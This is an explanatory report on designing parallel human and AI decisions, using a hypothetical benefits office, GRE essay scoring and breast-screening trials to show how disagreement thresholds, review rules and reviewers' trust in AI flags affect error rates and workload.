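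Paying people to decide independently does not reliably make them do so. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people identify distorted images with an AI's suggestion in view. One group earned a flat bonus for each correct answer they gave after choosing to solve the image themselves instead of accepting the suggestion. They openly accepted it 13% of the time, compared with 51% in a group without a bonus. But "own" answers that matched the AI's were more common, at 45% against 17%, and overall accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Some of those matches must have been honest agreement, though several participants admitted to claiming the bonus for answers they would have accepted anyway. A bonus paid only where the AI's confidence was low raised accuracy to 65.3%.

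In that experiment, people saw the AI's answer before choosing to work alone, whereas a parallel determination prevents officers from seeing it first. The office's main task is then to ensure that officers are not penalized or given extra work when a dispute arises. They should not have to write an extra report or defend their answer, and the time a dispute takes should not count against a daily quota. Scoring officers on the disputes they lose is also a mistake, because they can protect their score by agreeing with the AI. It is fairer to score them on a random sample of all their claims, including those on which the AI agreed.

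### Signs that the decisions are no longer separate

To find out whether the AI influences its officers, an office has to look at its records, because asking the officers will not reveal much. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued homes after seeing asking prices that the researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed the agents as much as the students, but most of the agents denied it, while the students admitted it.

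The office first needs to check whether the disagreement rate has fallen. If it has, the office needs to measure both error rates again, because the fall is an improvement only if the AI or the officers have become more accurate. If neither error rate has changed, the joint error has risen, as in the copying example.

Very short decision times are a weaker sign of copying. In the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, the flat-bonus group got through the most images in the time allowed, which is consistent with copying. But an experienced officer may need only a minute for a simple claim. Times are more informative when an office compares them with the length of the file or checks whether the officer opened the attachment that decided the case.

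The log records who opened the AI's answer and whether they then asked to change their own, which makes changed answers easier to interpret. If 45 of 50 changes move towards the AI's answer, officers are deferring to it, even if each officer gives a good reason.

### Planting claims with known answers

In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes that organisations plant known errors among the cases their reviewers check and measure how often the reviewers catch them. Neely reports no results from trying this. The method also needs some adapting for parallel determinations, because the officer has no AI answer to check.

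One version uses closed claims that the AI gets wrong and for which a full review has established the correct answer. The office changes the names and dates, puts the claims into the ordinary queue, and makes sure that no payment or letter follows. It also gives the claims to a few officers who have never worked with the AI. If the regular officers give the AI's wrong answer more often than these officers do, they are probably seeing or guessing the AI's answer.

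Occasional copying is easier to detect with more planted claims. Suppose the comparison group is wrong on 20% of them. With 50 planted claims, officers who work separately should get about 10 wrong, while officers who copy the AI on 30% of claims should get about 22 wrong, far more than chance would explain. Officers who copy on 10% of claims would get only about 14 wrong, which could easily be bad luck. With 200 planted claims, officers who work separately would get about 40 wrong and those who copy on 10% would get about 56 wrong, so the office could be fairly confident that something was wrong.

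A second test uses a coin toss, as the Anthropic trial did. For a batch of closed claims, the system randomly stores "grant" or "deny" where the AI's answer would normally go. Officers who cannot see the stored answer should match it about half the time. If they match it 65% of the time over several hundred claims, the answers are leaking. The test does not detect officers guessing what the AI would say, because the stored answers are random. An office that passes this test but fails on the claims the AI gets wrong should therefore check its incentives, the hints in its files and its officers' use of chatbots before its access controls.

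Staff should know that the office plants fake claims, but not which ones are fake. Otherwise the first officer to discover one will reasonably feel spied on.

### What separation costs

An officer who works without the AI loses its help, which may be considerable. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026) reports that in the Anthropic trial, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The comparison was not randomised. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026) reports that the 11 analysts in the comparison group chose not to use AI, and they may have differed from the other 50 in skill or effort. The gap is still too large to dismiss.

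Whether help is worth having depends on how much it increases shared mistakes. Suppose it halves the officer's error rate in the 10,000-claim example, from 10% to 5%. If errors stay independent, the final error falls from 1.9% to 1.2%. If the help also raises the error correlation to 0.3, the final error rises to 3.0%. The two effects cancel out when the correlation is about 0.12. If an office's errors already have a correlation of 0.15 without help, the same help lowers the final error as long as the correlation stays below about 0.33.

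A strict ban on assistance could be the wrong choice where unaided officers make many careless mistakes. Some kinds of help, such as searching the file for a word, putting the documents in date order or counting the weeks between two events, reveal little about the AI's answer. Translation is riskier. If the tool turns "the brakes were failing" into "the brakes were noisy" and the officer and the AI both work from the translation, they may both refuse the claim.

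KIberblick reports that Anthropic researchers suggest having agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. A two-sided brief would reveal less of the AI's view than a recommendation would, but the AI would still choose which facts to include, and any fact it overlooked would be missing from both sides.

Help can also come after the officer's answer is locked. For example, a tool might flag that the officer never opened the second email. If the officer then wants to change the answer, the claim goes to full review under the second rule, which takes more staff time but keeps the original answer on record. An office can test each kind of help on past claims by giving it to a random half of its officers. It should then compare the two halves on joint errors as well as on the officers' own error rates.

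## Defining disagreement and setting the AI's threshold

Before software can compare two decisions, the office has to define what counts as a match. An officer and an AI may both enter "deny" for different reasons, the officer because the claimant resigned without good cause and the AI because she had earned too little in the past year. If the answer is a sum of money or a mark, the office also has to set how far apart the two answers can be and still match.

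### Outcomes and reasons

Comparing only outcomes takes little work, and it is enough when the reason for a decision doesn't affect the claimant. Often, though, the reason matters. Suppose a worker who resigns without good cause loses benefit for six weeks, while one dismissed for misconduct loses it for six months. An officer who enters "deny" for resignation and an AI that enters "deny" for misconduct have made different decisions. The office can list "deny, resigned" and "deny, misconduct" as separate answers, so that a mismatch between them goes to review like any other disagreement.

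Cases where the officer and the AI reach the same decision for conflicting reasons are harder to handle. Suppose the officer refuses the forklift claim because the woman never reported the brakes, and the AI refuses it because she reported them and the employer repaired them. At least one has misread the file, but the refusal may still be correct. Reasons that differ without conflicting are weaker evidence of a mistake, since a claim can fail on two grounds.

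Reviewing cases where the officer and the AI reach the same outcome for conflicting reasons can catch errors they share, which comparing outcomes cannot. But most shared answers are right, so most of these reviews will be of correct decisions. In the original example of 10,000 claims, the officer and the AI agreed correctly on 8,100 and made the same mistake on 100. Suppose their reasons conflict in 10% of the correct cases and 60% of the wrong ones. The office then has 870 more reviews, 60 of them of wrong decisions. If reviewers are wrong on 5% of these claims too, they will get 43.5 wrong on average, 16.5 fewer than without the reviews. At five readings per review, the 870 reviews take as much work as 4,350 readings. That is about 260 readings for each mistake prevented, compared with 11 for ordinary disputes.

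On a yes-or-no question, reviewing a group of agreed cases reduces errors only if the share of wrong decisions in the group is higher than the review's error rate. Here those rates are 6.9% and 5%, so the reviews barely help.

Even when a refusal is correct, a claimant who is given the wrong reason for it may spend her appeal arguing the wrong point. A reviewer could correct the reason without deciding the whole claim again. Comparing written reasons takes judgement, and an AI's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. It is more practical to have both deciders choose from a short list of grounds, and to compare their choices only when both refuse.

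### How far apart two numbers may be

If a benefit follows from a fixed formula, even a one-dollar difference between the human's and the AI's amounts means at least one is wrong. The office should also compare inputs, such as hours and weekly pay, because wrong inputs can produce the same total.

Two numerical estimates rarely match exactly, so they should count as disagreeing only when the gap between them exceeds a set limit. Suppose an officer and an AI each estimate the cost of repairing a car, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $100. The gap between their estimates then has a standard deviation of $141 ($100 × √2). With a limit of $100, 48% of cases go to review, compared with 16% at $200 and 3% at $300. Changing the limit does not help detect an error that both make, such as when both estimates are $150 too low because the officer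 and the AI missed a bent axle.

The office must also decide what to pay when the two figures are within the limit. The average of the two has a standard deviation of $71, so it is usually closer to the truth than the officer's figure. Under these assumptions, the average is just as accurate when the figures are far apart as when they are close. A large gap signals a less accurate average only if some errors are far bigger than usual, for example because someone typed an extra zero.

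A small difference between the human's and the AI's figures can still matter near a cut-off. If one figure puts income $5 below the limit for a benefit and the other puts it $5 above, the claim should go to review.

### Pairing a human marker with a machine

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE test for graduate admissions in the United States, has paired human and automated essay marking since 2008. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) describes the rules. Previously, two people marked each essay on a six-point scale. ETS averaged their marks if they were within one point of each other and otherwise brought in a third person. ETS then replaced one of the two original markers with e-rater, software that predicts the mark a person would give from features such as grammar, organisation and vocabulary.

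Under the new rule, a second person marked an essay if the human and e-rater marks differed by more than half a point, but the e-rater mark never counted towards the final mark. Suppose the first person gave an essay a 4. If e-rater gave it 4.3, the final mark was 4. If e-rater gave it 4.8, a second person marked it. If that person gave it a 5, the final mark was 4.5, the average of the two human marks. If that person gave it a 6, a third person marked it, because the two human marks were more than a point apart.

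ETS chose the half-point limit because it left no group of test takers with a worrying difference in scores. E-rater marked test takers in China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than people did on one type of essay, and African American test takers up to 0.18 standard deviations lower on another. ETS expected 41% of essays of the first type and 47% of the second to need more than one human mark under this stricter limit, which would still avoid more than half of the second readings.

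Wendler and Bridgeman also report a study of 5,950 people who had taken the GRE twice. It compared the scores produced by several ways of marking one sitting with the score from the other sitting, which was based on at least four human marks.

| Marking of each essay | Scores within half a point of the other sitting |
|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% |
| One person, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% |
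| Two people | 76.6% |
| One person and e-rater, combined | 77.7% |

The check achieved about 70% of the improvement that a second person would have brought. Combining the marks improved scores more, as averaging does in the car repair example, but it would also have put e-rater's differences between groups into people's scores. When e-rater is only a check, such a bias mostly creates extra marking. Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, deliberately introduced a bias and found that the need for extra marking rose by 5% to 8%, while the final scores agreed more closely with all-human marking.

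The check also protects against essays written to fool the software. ETS invited writing experts to try, and its e-rater software gave too high a score to 26 of the 30 essays they wrote for that purpose. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) describes one that repeated several paragraphs 37 times. E-rater gave it the highest mark and people gave it the lowest, a gap that would have sent it to a second person. ETS later fixed that weakness.

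Zhang points out that people can judge an essay's argument and factual accuracy, which the automated systems of the time could not. Matching human and automated marks were therefore given for partly different reasons, which ETS could not have required to match. If e-rater and the human both gave a 4, the human mark was less likely to be careless, but the match did not confirm that the argument deserved a 4.

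In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (2017), ETS researchers Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman argued for combining the marks after all. According to *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, by the test-preparation company PrepScholar, ETS averages the human and e-rater marks if they "closely agree", and otherwise averages two human marks. The account of scoring in ETS's own *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) mentions an e-rater mark but gives no limit for disagreement and no formula for combining the marks. The test has had only one essay since September 2023. Under the rules in ETS's *GRE Information Bulletin* (2026), test takers can pay for a review of their writing score, which may raise or lower it.

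ETS has moved further from pairing human and AI scores in the TOEFL, its English test. In 2013, Zhang described a TOEFL essay score that combined human and e-rater marks. For the version introduced in January 2026, ETS states in its *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* that its AI engine scores the writing and speaking answers, and that human marks remain important because the engine learns from them. According to an ETS document quoted by the independent blog TOEFL Resources, people review a sample of the machine-scored answers. This arrangement is closer to AI scoring alone with spot checks than to a parallel determination.

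### Moving the threshold on a yes-or-no question

A yes-or-no question has no tolerance to set, but the office can still change how often the AI disagrees with its officers by moving the AI's threshold. Suppose the office checks 10,000 claims for forged documents, and 100 of them contain one. Officers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so an officer alone misses 20 forgeries and wrongly flags 495 honest claims. Suppose also that the AI's errors are independent of the officer's among both the forged and the honest claims.

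At its first threshold, the AI has the same sensitivity and specificity as the officers. There are 4 forgeries that both miss (20% of 20% of 100) and 25 honest claims that both wrongly flag, and they disagree on 973 claims. The office then lowers the threshold, which raises the AI's sensitivity to 90% and cuts its specificity to 85%. The table shows both settings and the two extremes. The last two columns assume that ties are broken by a second officer who is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors.

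| AI setting | Sent to second officer | Forgeries both miss | Honest claims both flag | Forgeries missed in the end | Honest claims flagged in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 575 | 20 | 0 | 36 | 25 |
| 80% / 95% | 973 | 4 | 25 | 10 | 72 |
| 90% / 85% | 1,858 | 2 | 74 | 7 | 166 |
| Always flags | 9,425 | 0 | 495 | 4 | 965 |

Lowering the threshold from the second row to the third nearly doubles the number of disputes because almost all the claims are honest. The AI finds 10 more forgeries but wrongly flags 990 more honest claims, and officers clear 95% of those. Each additional forgery found in the end requires about 280 more second readings and leads to about 29 more false accusations. If half the claims contained forgeries, the same change would be much easier to justify.

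If the AI flags every claim or none, it only sets the rule for combining two officers' judgments. When it never flags a claim, the first officer's verdict of "honest" is always final and a verdict of "forged" always goes to a second officer, so a claim needs two human flags to count as forged. When it always flags, one flag from either officer is enough. Berger and colleagues note that the economists Sah and Stiglitz called these two structures hierarchies and polyarchies in 1986. A hierarchy suits investments, where a bad purchase is the worse error, and a polyarchy suits cancer screening, where a missed tumour is the worse error.

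An AI that distinguishes between cases can do better than a fixed rule. Berger and colleagues found at least one threshold in each of their six datasets at which the tie-break design had a higher true-positive rate and a lower false-positive rate than a three-person majority vote.

The best threshold for a tie-break is generally not the best one for the AI alone. In a tie-break, the AI's answer changes the result only when the two officers would disagree. In the example, they would disagree on 32% of forged claims but only 9.5% of honest ones. Their disagreement is itself a sign of forgery, and the threshold should allow for it. If *x* is the AI's well-calibrated estimate of the chance that a claim contains a forgery, the AI should flag the claim when

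*x* / (1 − *x*) > (9.5% × harm of a false accusation) / (32% × harm of a missed forgery)

If the two harms are equal, the AI should flag any claim with an estimate above 23%, whereas the threshold for an AI deciding alone should be 50%. If a false accusation is ten times as harmful, the thresholds are 75% and 91%. The formula leaves out the work of second readings, which is a reason to set the threshold somewhat higher when most claims are honest.

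### One-sided rules

An office can also review only some kinds of disagreement and let the officer's answer stand in the others. The next table shows how many mistakes never reach a reviewer, with the AI still at 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| When a claim goes to review | Reviews | Forgeries passed without review | Honest claims stopped without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer and the AI disagree | 973 | 4 | 25 |
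| Only the AI flags it | 486 | 4 | 495 |
| Only the officer flags it | 486 | 20 | 25 |
| Either or both flag it | 1,061 | 4 | 0 |

Reviewing only the claims that the AI alone flags halves the work and still catches most of the forgeries that officers miss, but it lets every false accusation by an officer stand. This rule makes more sense in screening, where a "yes" leads to another test, than in a benefits office, where a "yes" stops someone's income. Reviewing only the claims that the officer alone flags protects honest claimants just as well as reviewing every disagreement, but does nothing about the forgeries that officers miss.

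Under the last rule, no claim is refused without a review, and this takes only 9% more reviews than the ordinary rule. The additional reviews cover the 89 claims that both deciders flag, 28% of which are honest. With a review error rate of 5%, these reviews prevent more mistakes than they cause. At the AI's lower threshold, just over half of the claims that both flag would be honest. Only 4 of the 8,939 claims that both deciders clear contain a forgery, so reviewing all of them would do more harm than good. Reviewing claims before refusing them may also help where the law restricts automated refusals.

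The office could also apply two thresholds to one AI score, using the lower one to check an officer's finding of "honest" and the higher one to check a finding of "forged". A claim that scores between them would go to review whatever the officer decided. This would take 1,915 reviews, and the officer and the AI would pass 2 forgeries and stop 25 honest claims without review. The lower threshold alone would take 1,858 reviews and stop 74 honest claims without review. Adding the higher threshold would therefore avoid 49 unreviewed false accusations for 57 more reviews, which looks like a good exchange.

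### Fitting the threshold to the review team

A threshold that best balances errors may still produce more disputes than reviewers can handle. Suppose the 10,000 claims arrive over 50 weeks, and the review team from the earlier queueing example can handle 40 files a week. The higher threshold produces about 19 disputes a week with an average wait of about an hour, while the lower one produces about 37 with an average wait of 13 hours.

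The office can find a workable threshold by running the AI on past claims that officers decided separately. It counts the disagreements and both kinds of error at each threshold, discards any threshold that would overload the reviewers, and chooses the least harmful of the rest. Just minimising disputes would be a mistake, because in the threshold table the AI that never flags anything produces the fewest disputes, but the office then misses 36 forgeries, compared with 20 for one officer alone.

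A Hungarian breast screening provider adjusted its threshold for this reason in 2022. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, and a third settled their disagreements. If the radiologists cleared a woman but the AI flagged her images, another radiologist reviewed them with the suspicious areas marked. The AI could not reverse a decision to recall her. Because this one-sided rule was added to double reading, it could find more cancers but could not reduce the number of readings.

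In a pilot at four sites, the AI flagged 11.2% of 9,112 cases for this extra review. That was too many for the staff, so the provider raised the threshold before regular use began, and the AI then flagged 7.4% of 15,953 cases. The extra reviews found 13 more cancers in the pilot (1.4 per 1,000 women) and 11 more in regular use (0.7 per 1,000).

The higher threshold may not explain that fall. In the pilot, three radiologists read every flagged case before one of them made the final decision, while in regular use only one radiologist read each one. The two ordinary readers also found more cancers per 1,000 women in the later period, which left fewer for the AI to find.

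Ng and colleagues also simulated an even higher threshold on the same cases, which gives a cleaner comparison. Across the four-site pilot and regular use, it would have cut the extra reviews from 2,210 to 731 and still found 21 of the 24 additional cancers. That is one cancer for every 35 reviews, compared with one for every 493 among the 1,479 reviews avoided. The simulation assumes that radiologists would have made the same decisions with a shorter list of cases. Several members of the team worked for Kheiron, the company that sold the AI.

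The average over all the reviews, one cancer for every 92, does not show this difference. A service considering a lower threshold needs the figure for the additional reviews alone, and has to decide whether finding one more cancer justifies about 490 of them. It may also have to set the threshold again when its equipment or the AI changes, as happened in NHS breast screening.

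## Running the full review, and what breast screening shows

Reviewers settle every disagreement, so the design corrects mistakes only as well as they do. An office has to decide in advance who will review, what they will see and what they may do. The best evidence on such reviews comes from breast screening, where services have long used two readers and can later find out which women had cancer.

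### Setting up the review

The main choice is between one reviewer and a panel. In the example of 10,000 claims, using one senior officer per review instead of two would save 4,500 readings over 1,800 disputes. If a single reviewer is wrong on 8% of disputes and a pair on 5%, the office would also make 54 more wrong decisions, one for every 83 readings saved. The office could instead start with one reviewer and add a second only when the first is unsure or intends to refuse the claim.

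A larger panel also reduces the work the AI saves. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* estimates that a service in Aberdeen could cut its readings by 31% with one reviewer per dispute, 25% with two and 19% with three. If an office uses two reviewers, each should write down an answer before they talk, because otherwise one may follow the other.

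A reviewer who knows that a yes-or-no claim is in dispute also knows that one decider answered "grant" and the other "deny", so the office can hide only which answer came from the AI. It makes sense for reviewers to read the file and note a provisional view, then see both sets of reasons without names, and then decide. Removing the names will not always hide the source, because an AI's writing may be easy to recognise. Hiding it is also not always better, since the radiologists studied by Sossavi and colleagues corrected more mistakes when they knew the source.

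Reviewers also need the power to seek new evidence. Without the maintenance log, a review of the forklift claim would only have been a third reading of the same papers. Reviewers should be allowed to answer "not enough evidence yet", but only if they name the missing document and set a date for getting it.

Finally, reviewers should give short reasons whichever side they take. If only overruling the AI required an explanation, agreeing with it would be the quickest way to clear a file. The office can also use the reasons to learn what to fix. In Aberdeen, senior readers dismissed 1,290 of the 1,345 cases that the AI had flagged and routine screening had cleared. For 54% of the dismissed cases, their reason was that nothing had changed since the woman's previous X-rays. The AI did not use previous X-rays, so adding them could improve it.

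### The NHS study

Warren and colleagues tested how arbitration, which decides whether to recall a woman for more tests, works when a Google AI replaces the second reader. They analysed the records of 45,602 women from two London centres, after starting with 50,000 and removing those the AI could not process and a few with poor documentation.

The study compared two ways of reading the same women's screening images. In the human arm, the researchers used the decisions that two readers had made at the time. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. Under each centre's own rule, 3,449 cases needed arbitration in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm.

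Twenty-two experienced readers arbitrated these 8,732 cases in pairs, and their decisions did not affect anyone's care. Each pair looked at the X-rays, and at any from the previous screening, before seeing the earlier opinions. In the AI arm, they also saw boxes that the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, so they knew which opinion came from the AI. They did not see a score or explanation from it.

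Records covering the next 39 months showed that 723 of the women had cancer. The original screening had found 352 of these cancers. Another 136 were interval cancers, which appear between screenings, and the next routine screening found 235. The table shows the share each arm caught. Under "Before", a woman counts as flagged if either decider flagged her.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
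|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (sensitivity) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer whom the arm cleared (specificity) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

After arbitration, the AI arm was "non-inferior" on both sensitivity and specificity, meaning the researchers could rule out that it was more than five percentage points worse. For sensitivity, the margin of error ran from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better. Sensitivity looks low in both arms because it counts cancers found up to three years later, some of which nobody could have seen at the time. The 100% in the first row is true by definition, since the human readers had found those cancers.

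The AI's advantage before arbitration was in the cancers that appeared later. The percentages correspond to 124 of these 371 cancers flagged by the AI arm and 51 by the human arm, a difference of 73 women. After arbitration the figures were 31 and 21, a difference of 10.

### Reviewing disagreements or every recall

One of the two centres arbitrated only disagreements, as in an ordinary parallel determination. The other arbitrated every case that either decider wanted to recall, even when both did.

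| | Disagreements only, human arm | Disagreements only, AI arm | Every recall, human arm | Every recall, AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage readings | 46,038 | 23,019 | 45,166 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 | 2,558 | 3,125 |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.1% | 50.1% | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.4% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 96.6% |

Arbitrations rose by 142% at the first centre but by only 22% at the second, which had always reviewed more. The second centre's readers also flagged more healthy women at the first stage, and Warren and colleagues attribute this to the arbitration rule. A reader may well be more willing to flag a doubtful image when a colleague will check every flag. Arbitration then made the two centres' final results nearly the same.

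The first centre also became better at clearing healthy women when the AI replaced a reader, apparently because more of the doubtful recalls went to a pair of arbitrators, who could stop them. In the human arm, both readers flagged about 750 women, who went straight to further tests without arbitration. In the AI arm, the reader and the AI both flagged only about 360. At the second centre, arbitrators saw every recall in both arms, so there was no such gain.

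Warren and colleagues report time savings of 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, but these figures leave the human arm's arbitrations out of the baseline. At the first centre, the AI saved 23,019 readings but added 1,267 arbitrations. If each arbitration counts as five readings, the net saving is 16,684 readings, or 36% of the 46,038 first-stage readings in the human arm. Adding the human arm's 891 arbitrations to the baseline reduces the saving to 33%. The same correction reduces the second centre's figure from 44% to 34%.

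The AI could not process mammograms from another 4,354 women, and these would still need two human readers. Counting those readings in both arms lowers the saving across the two centres to about 31%, close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues estimated. The figure of five readings per arbitration comes from a study published in 2005, in which an arbitration took 132 seconds and an ordinary reading took 25.

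### Why reviewers overruled the AI when it was right

The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and the next screening found the other 52.

The pairs nearly always recognised that the AI was right when the signs of cancer had been clear enough for readers to find it at the original screening, but they could not tell the AI's correct flags on later cancers from its false alarms. The AI had flagged about 332 of the cancers found at the original screening, and the pairs overruled it on 4% of them. It had flagged about 105 of the later cancers, and they overruled it on 76%, almost the same as the rate for its false alarms (74%, or 2,307 of 3,124).

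The study counts those flags as correct because the women had cancer, but some of them marked the wrong area. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of them the AI's boxes were somewhere else. If the pair had recalled one of these 36 women, doctors might have examined the wrong area and sent her home. In 24 of the other women the AI had marked only the cancer, and in 20 it had marked the cancer but also drawn boxes elsewhere. The remaining four had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked only one.

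The same thing can happen in a benefits office. Suppose the AI grants the forklift claim because it has misread the date of an email. A reviewer who spots the mistake might refuse the claim, even though the woman is entitled to benefit because her brakes were failing. To guard against this, a full review decides the case afresh.

Warren and colleagues discuss several reasons for the other mistakes. Three-quarters of the 93 women had X-rays from a previous screening, compared with half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. Readers may have seen no change since the earlier images, or discounted the AI because they knew it did not use those images. The AI also drew an average of 1.27 misplaced boxes on each woman's X-rays in the cases where it was overruled, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. An obviously wrong box may lead readers to distrust a correct one beside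 it.

Distrust may have played a part too. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI for this work before. More practice might help, but it didn't reduce the number of correct prompts readers dismissed in an older study, *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*. Six readers dismissed 32 of 192 correct computer prompts, 16 in the first half of the sessions and 16 in the second. Most of these pointed to nodules that were hard to see.

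Upholding every AI recall would have caught up to 93 more cancers, but it would also have recalled 2,307 more healthy women, or 25 for each additional cancer. Recalls in the human arm included fewer than five healthy women for each cancer, so it would be unfair to say the pairs should simply have deferred to the AI. Of the 8,732 cases the pairs arbitrated, 8,148 involved women without cancer, so dismissing a flag was usually correct. The pairs lacked a way to pick out the few flags that deserved another test.

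Warren and colleagues suggest that the AI could show how confident it is in each box, identify the kind of abnormality and take earlier X-rays into account. They also suggest sending women straight to further tests when the AI is very confident, or offering some women additional imaging or an earlier screening. They hope their findings will inform EDITH, a British trial about to begin recruiting, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix*.

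### A projection without live reviewers

The companion study by Kelly and colleagues, which used the same AI, projected a much more favourable result for cancer detection, with a rise of 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall and 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements. However, no one arbitrated these cases, so the projection counts cancers that would have reached arbitration or further tests, including those that arbitrators might have dismissed.

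In the study by Warren and colleagues, the AI arm had flagged 473 cancers before arbitration and the human arm 403, a gain of 17%. After arbitration the figures were 356 and 347, a gain of less than 3%, which is within the margin of error. An office that runs its AI on past claims and counts the officers' mistakes it would have flagged gets a figure like the one before arbitration. That count is an upper limit on the mistakes the design can correct. To find out how many would be corrected, the office needs reviewers to decide a sample of the disputes.

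Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI at 12 screening sites in London, without letting it affect anyone's care, and found that its threshold no longer suited the X-rays it received. They had set the threshold using images from about 2016, and the new images dated from late 2023 and early 2024. In the first weeks, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%.

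The researchers had aimed to keep the AI within two percentage points of the first reader. They could not yet know which women had cancer, so they compared the shares of women flagged instead, and raised the AI's threshold after about two weeks. The share flagged by the AI fell to 6.7% at the first service, just within the target. At the second, it fell only to 10.0%, compared with 4.7% for the first readers.

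A newer model of X-ray machine was probably part of the cause. In the older data, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women examined on the newer machine and 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor. The human readers had also become more selective. In a live service, these extra flags would have gone to the arbitrators. An office can avoid much of this trouble by running a new AI silently for a few weeks, and again whenever its forms, scanners or software change. The share of cases flagged is a good early warning, but it doesn't show whether the new threshold catches the right cases.

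### Stockholm and Germany

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which reviewers decided real cases as they arrived. Two radiologists and an AI separately read the X-rays of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her case and could see all the AI's scores and markings. Because every flag led to a discussion, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

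| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist plus the AI flagged 21% more cases than two radiologists did, but this led to 4% fewer recalls and 4% more cancers found. The London study found a similar gain in detection. The AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists and led to about half as many recalls, though people still discussed every case it flagged.

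Even here, the reviewers may have been too quick to dismiss the AI. When only the AI had flagged a woman, they knew that two radiologists had seen nothing suspicious, and Dembrower and colleagues think this "nudged" the reviewers towards clearing her. With one radiologist and an AI, only one person would have disagreed with the AI, so the trial may underestimate how well that pair would do.

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) later counted the cases according to who had flagged them.

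| Flagged by | Women flagged | Share recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 9 of 263 (3.4%) |
| The AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 19 of 86 (22%) |
| Two radiologists, but not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 9 of 360 (2.5%) |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 38.6% | 61 of 244 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 137 of 400 (34%) |

Reviewers recalled women flagged by only one radiologist three times as often as women flagged by only the AI, yet the AI's flags led to twice as many cancers being found. When both radiologists flagged a woman and the AI did not, reviewers recalled her more than half the time, although the radiologists were nearly always wrong.

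The figures suggest bias against the AI but do not prove it. Reviewers recalled women only for the AI's most convincing flags, so the 22% is weak evidence about the 1,800 women they cleared. The researchers acknowledge that the AI's flags may have involved less obvious signs, according to *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The cleared women need to be followed up to find out how many had cancer.

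Two other studies, the Aberdeen study and a German one, help with this question because their reviewers also examined women whom only the AI had flagged. The German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), added an AI to the usual two radiologists for 15,356 women. Three people, including a programme director, reviewed every flag.

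| Flagged only by the AI | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 10 |
| Aberdeen | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 8 |
| Germany | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 12 |

The German reviewers recalled nearly four times the share that the Stockholm reviewers did, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. This suggests that recalling many more women in Stockholm would mostly have produced false alarms. The comparison is rough, because the AI systems, thresholds and populations differed, and none of these counts includes cancers found later.

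The German study also shows the effect of adding an AI instead of replacing a reader. Reviews rose from 1,403 to 2,264, so each of the ten extra cancers took 86 more reviews and about 15 more recalls. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that tends to grow slowly, and Lehnen and colleagues say some might never have caused harm. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type. If the AI had replaced one of the two radiologists, it and the remaining radiologist would have found about 111 of the 115 cancers. The two radiologists found 105, but the difference could be due to chance.

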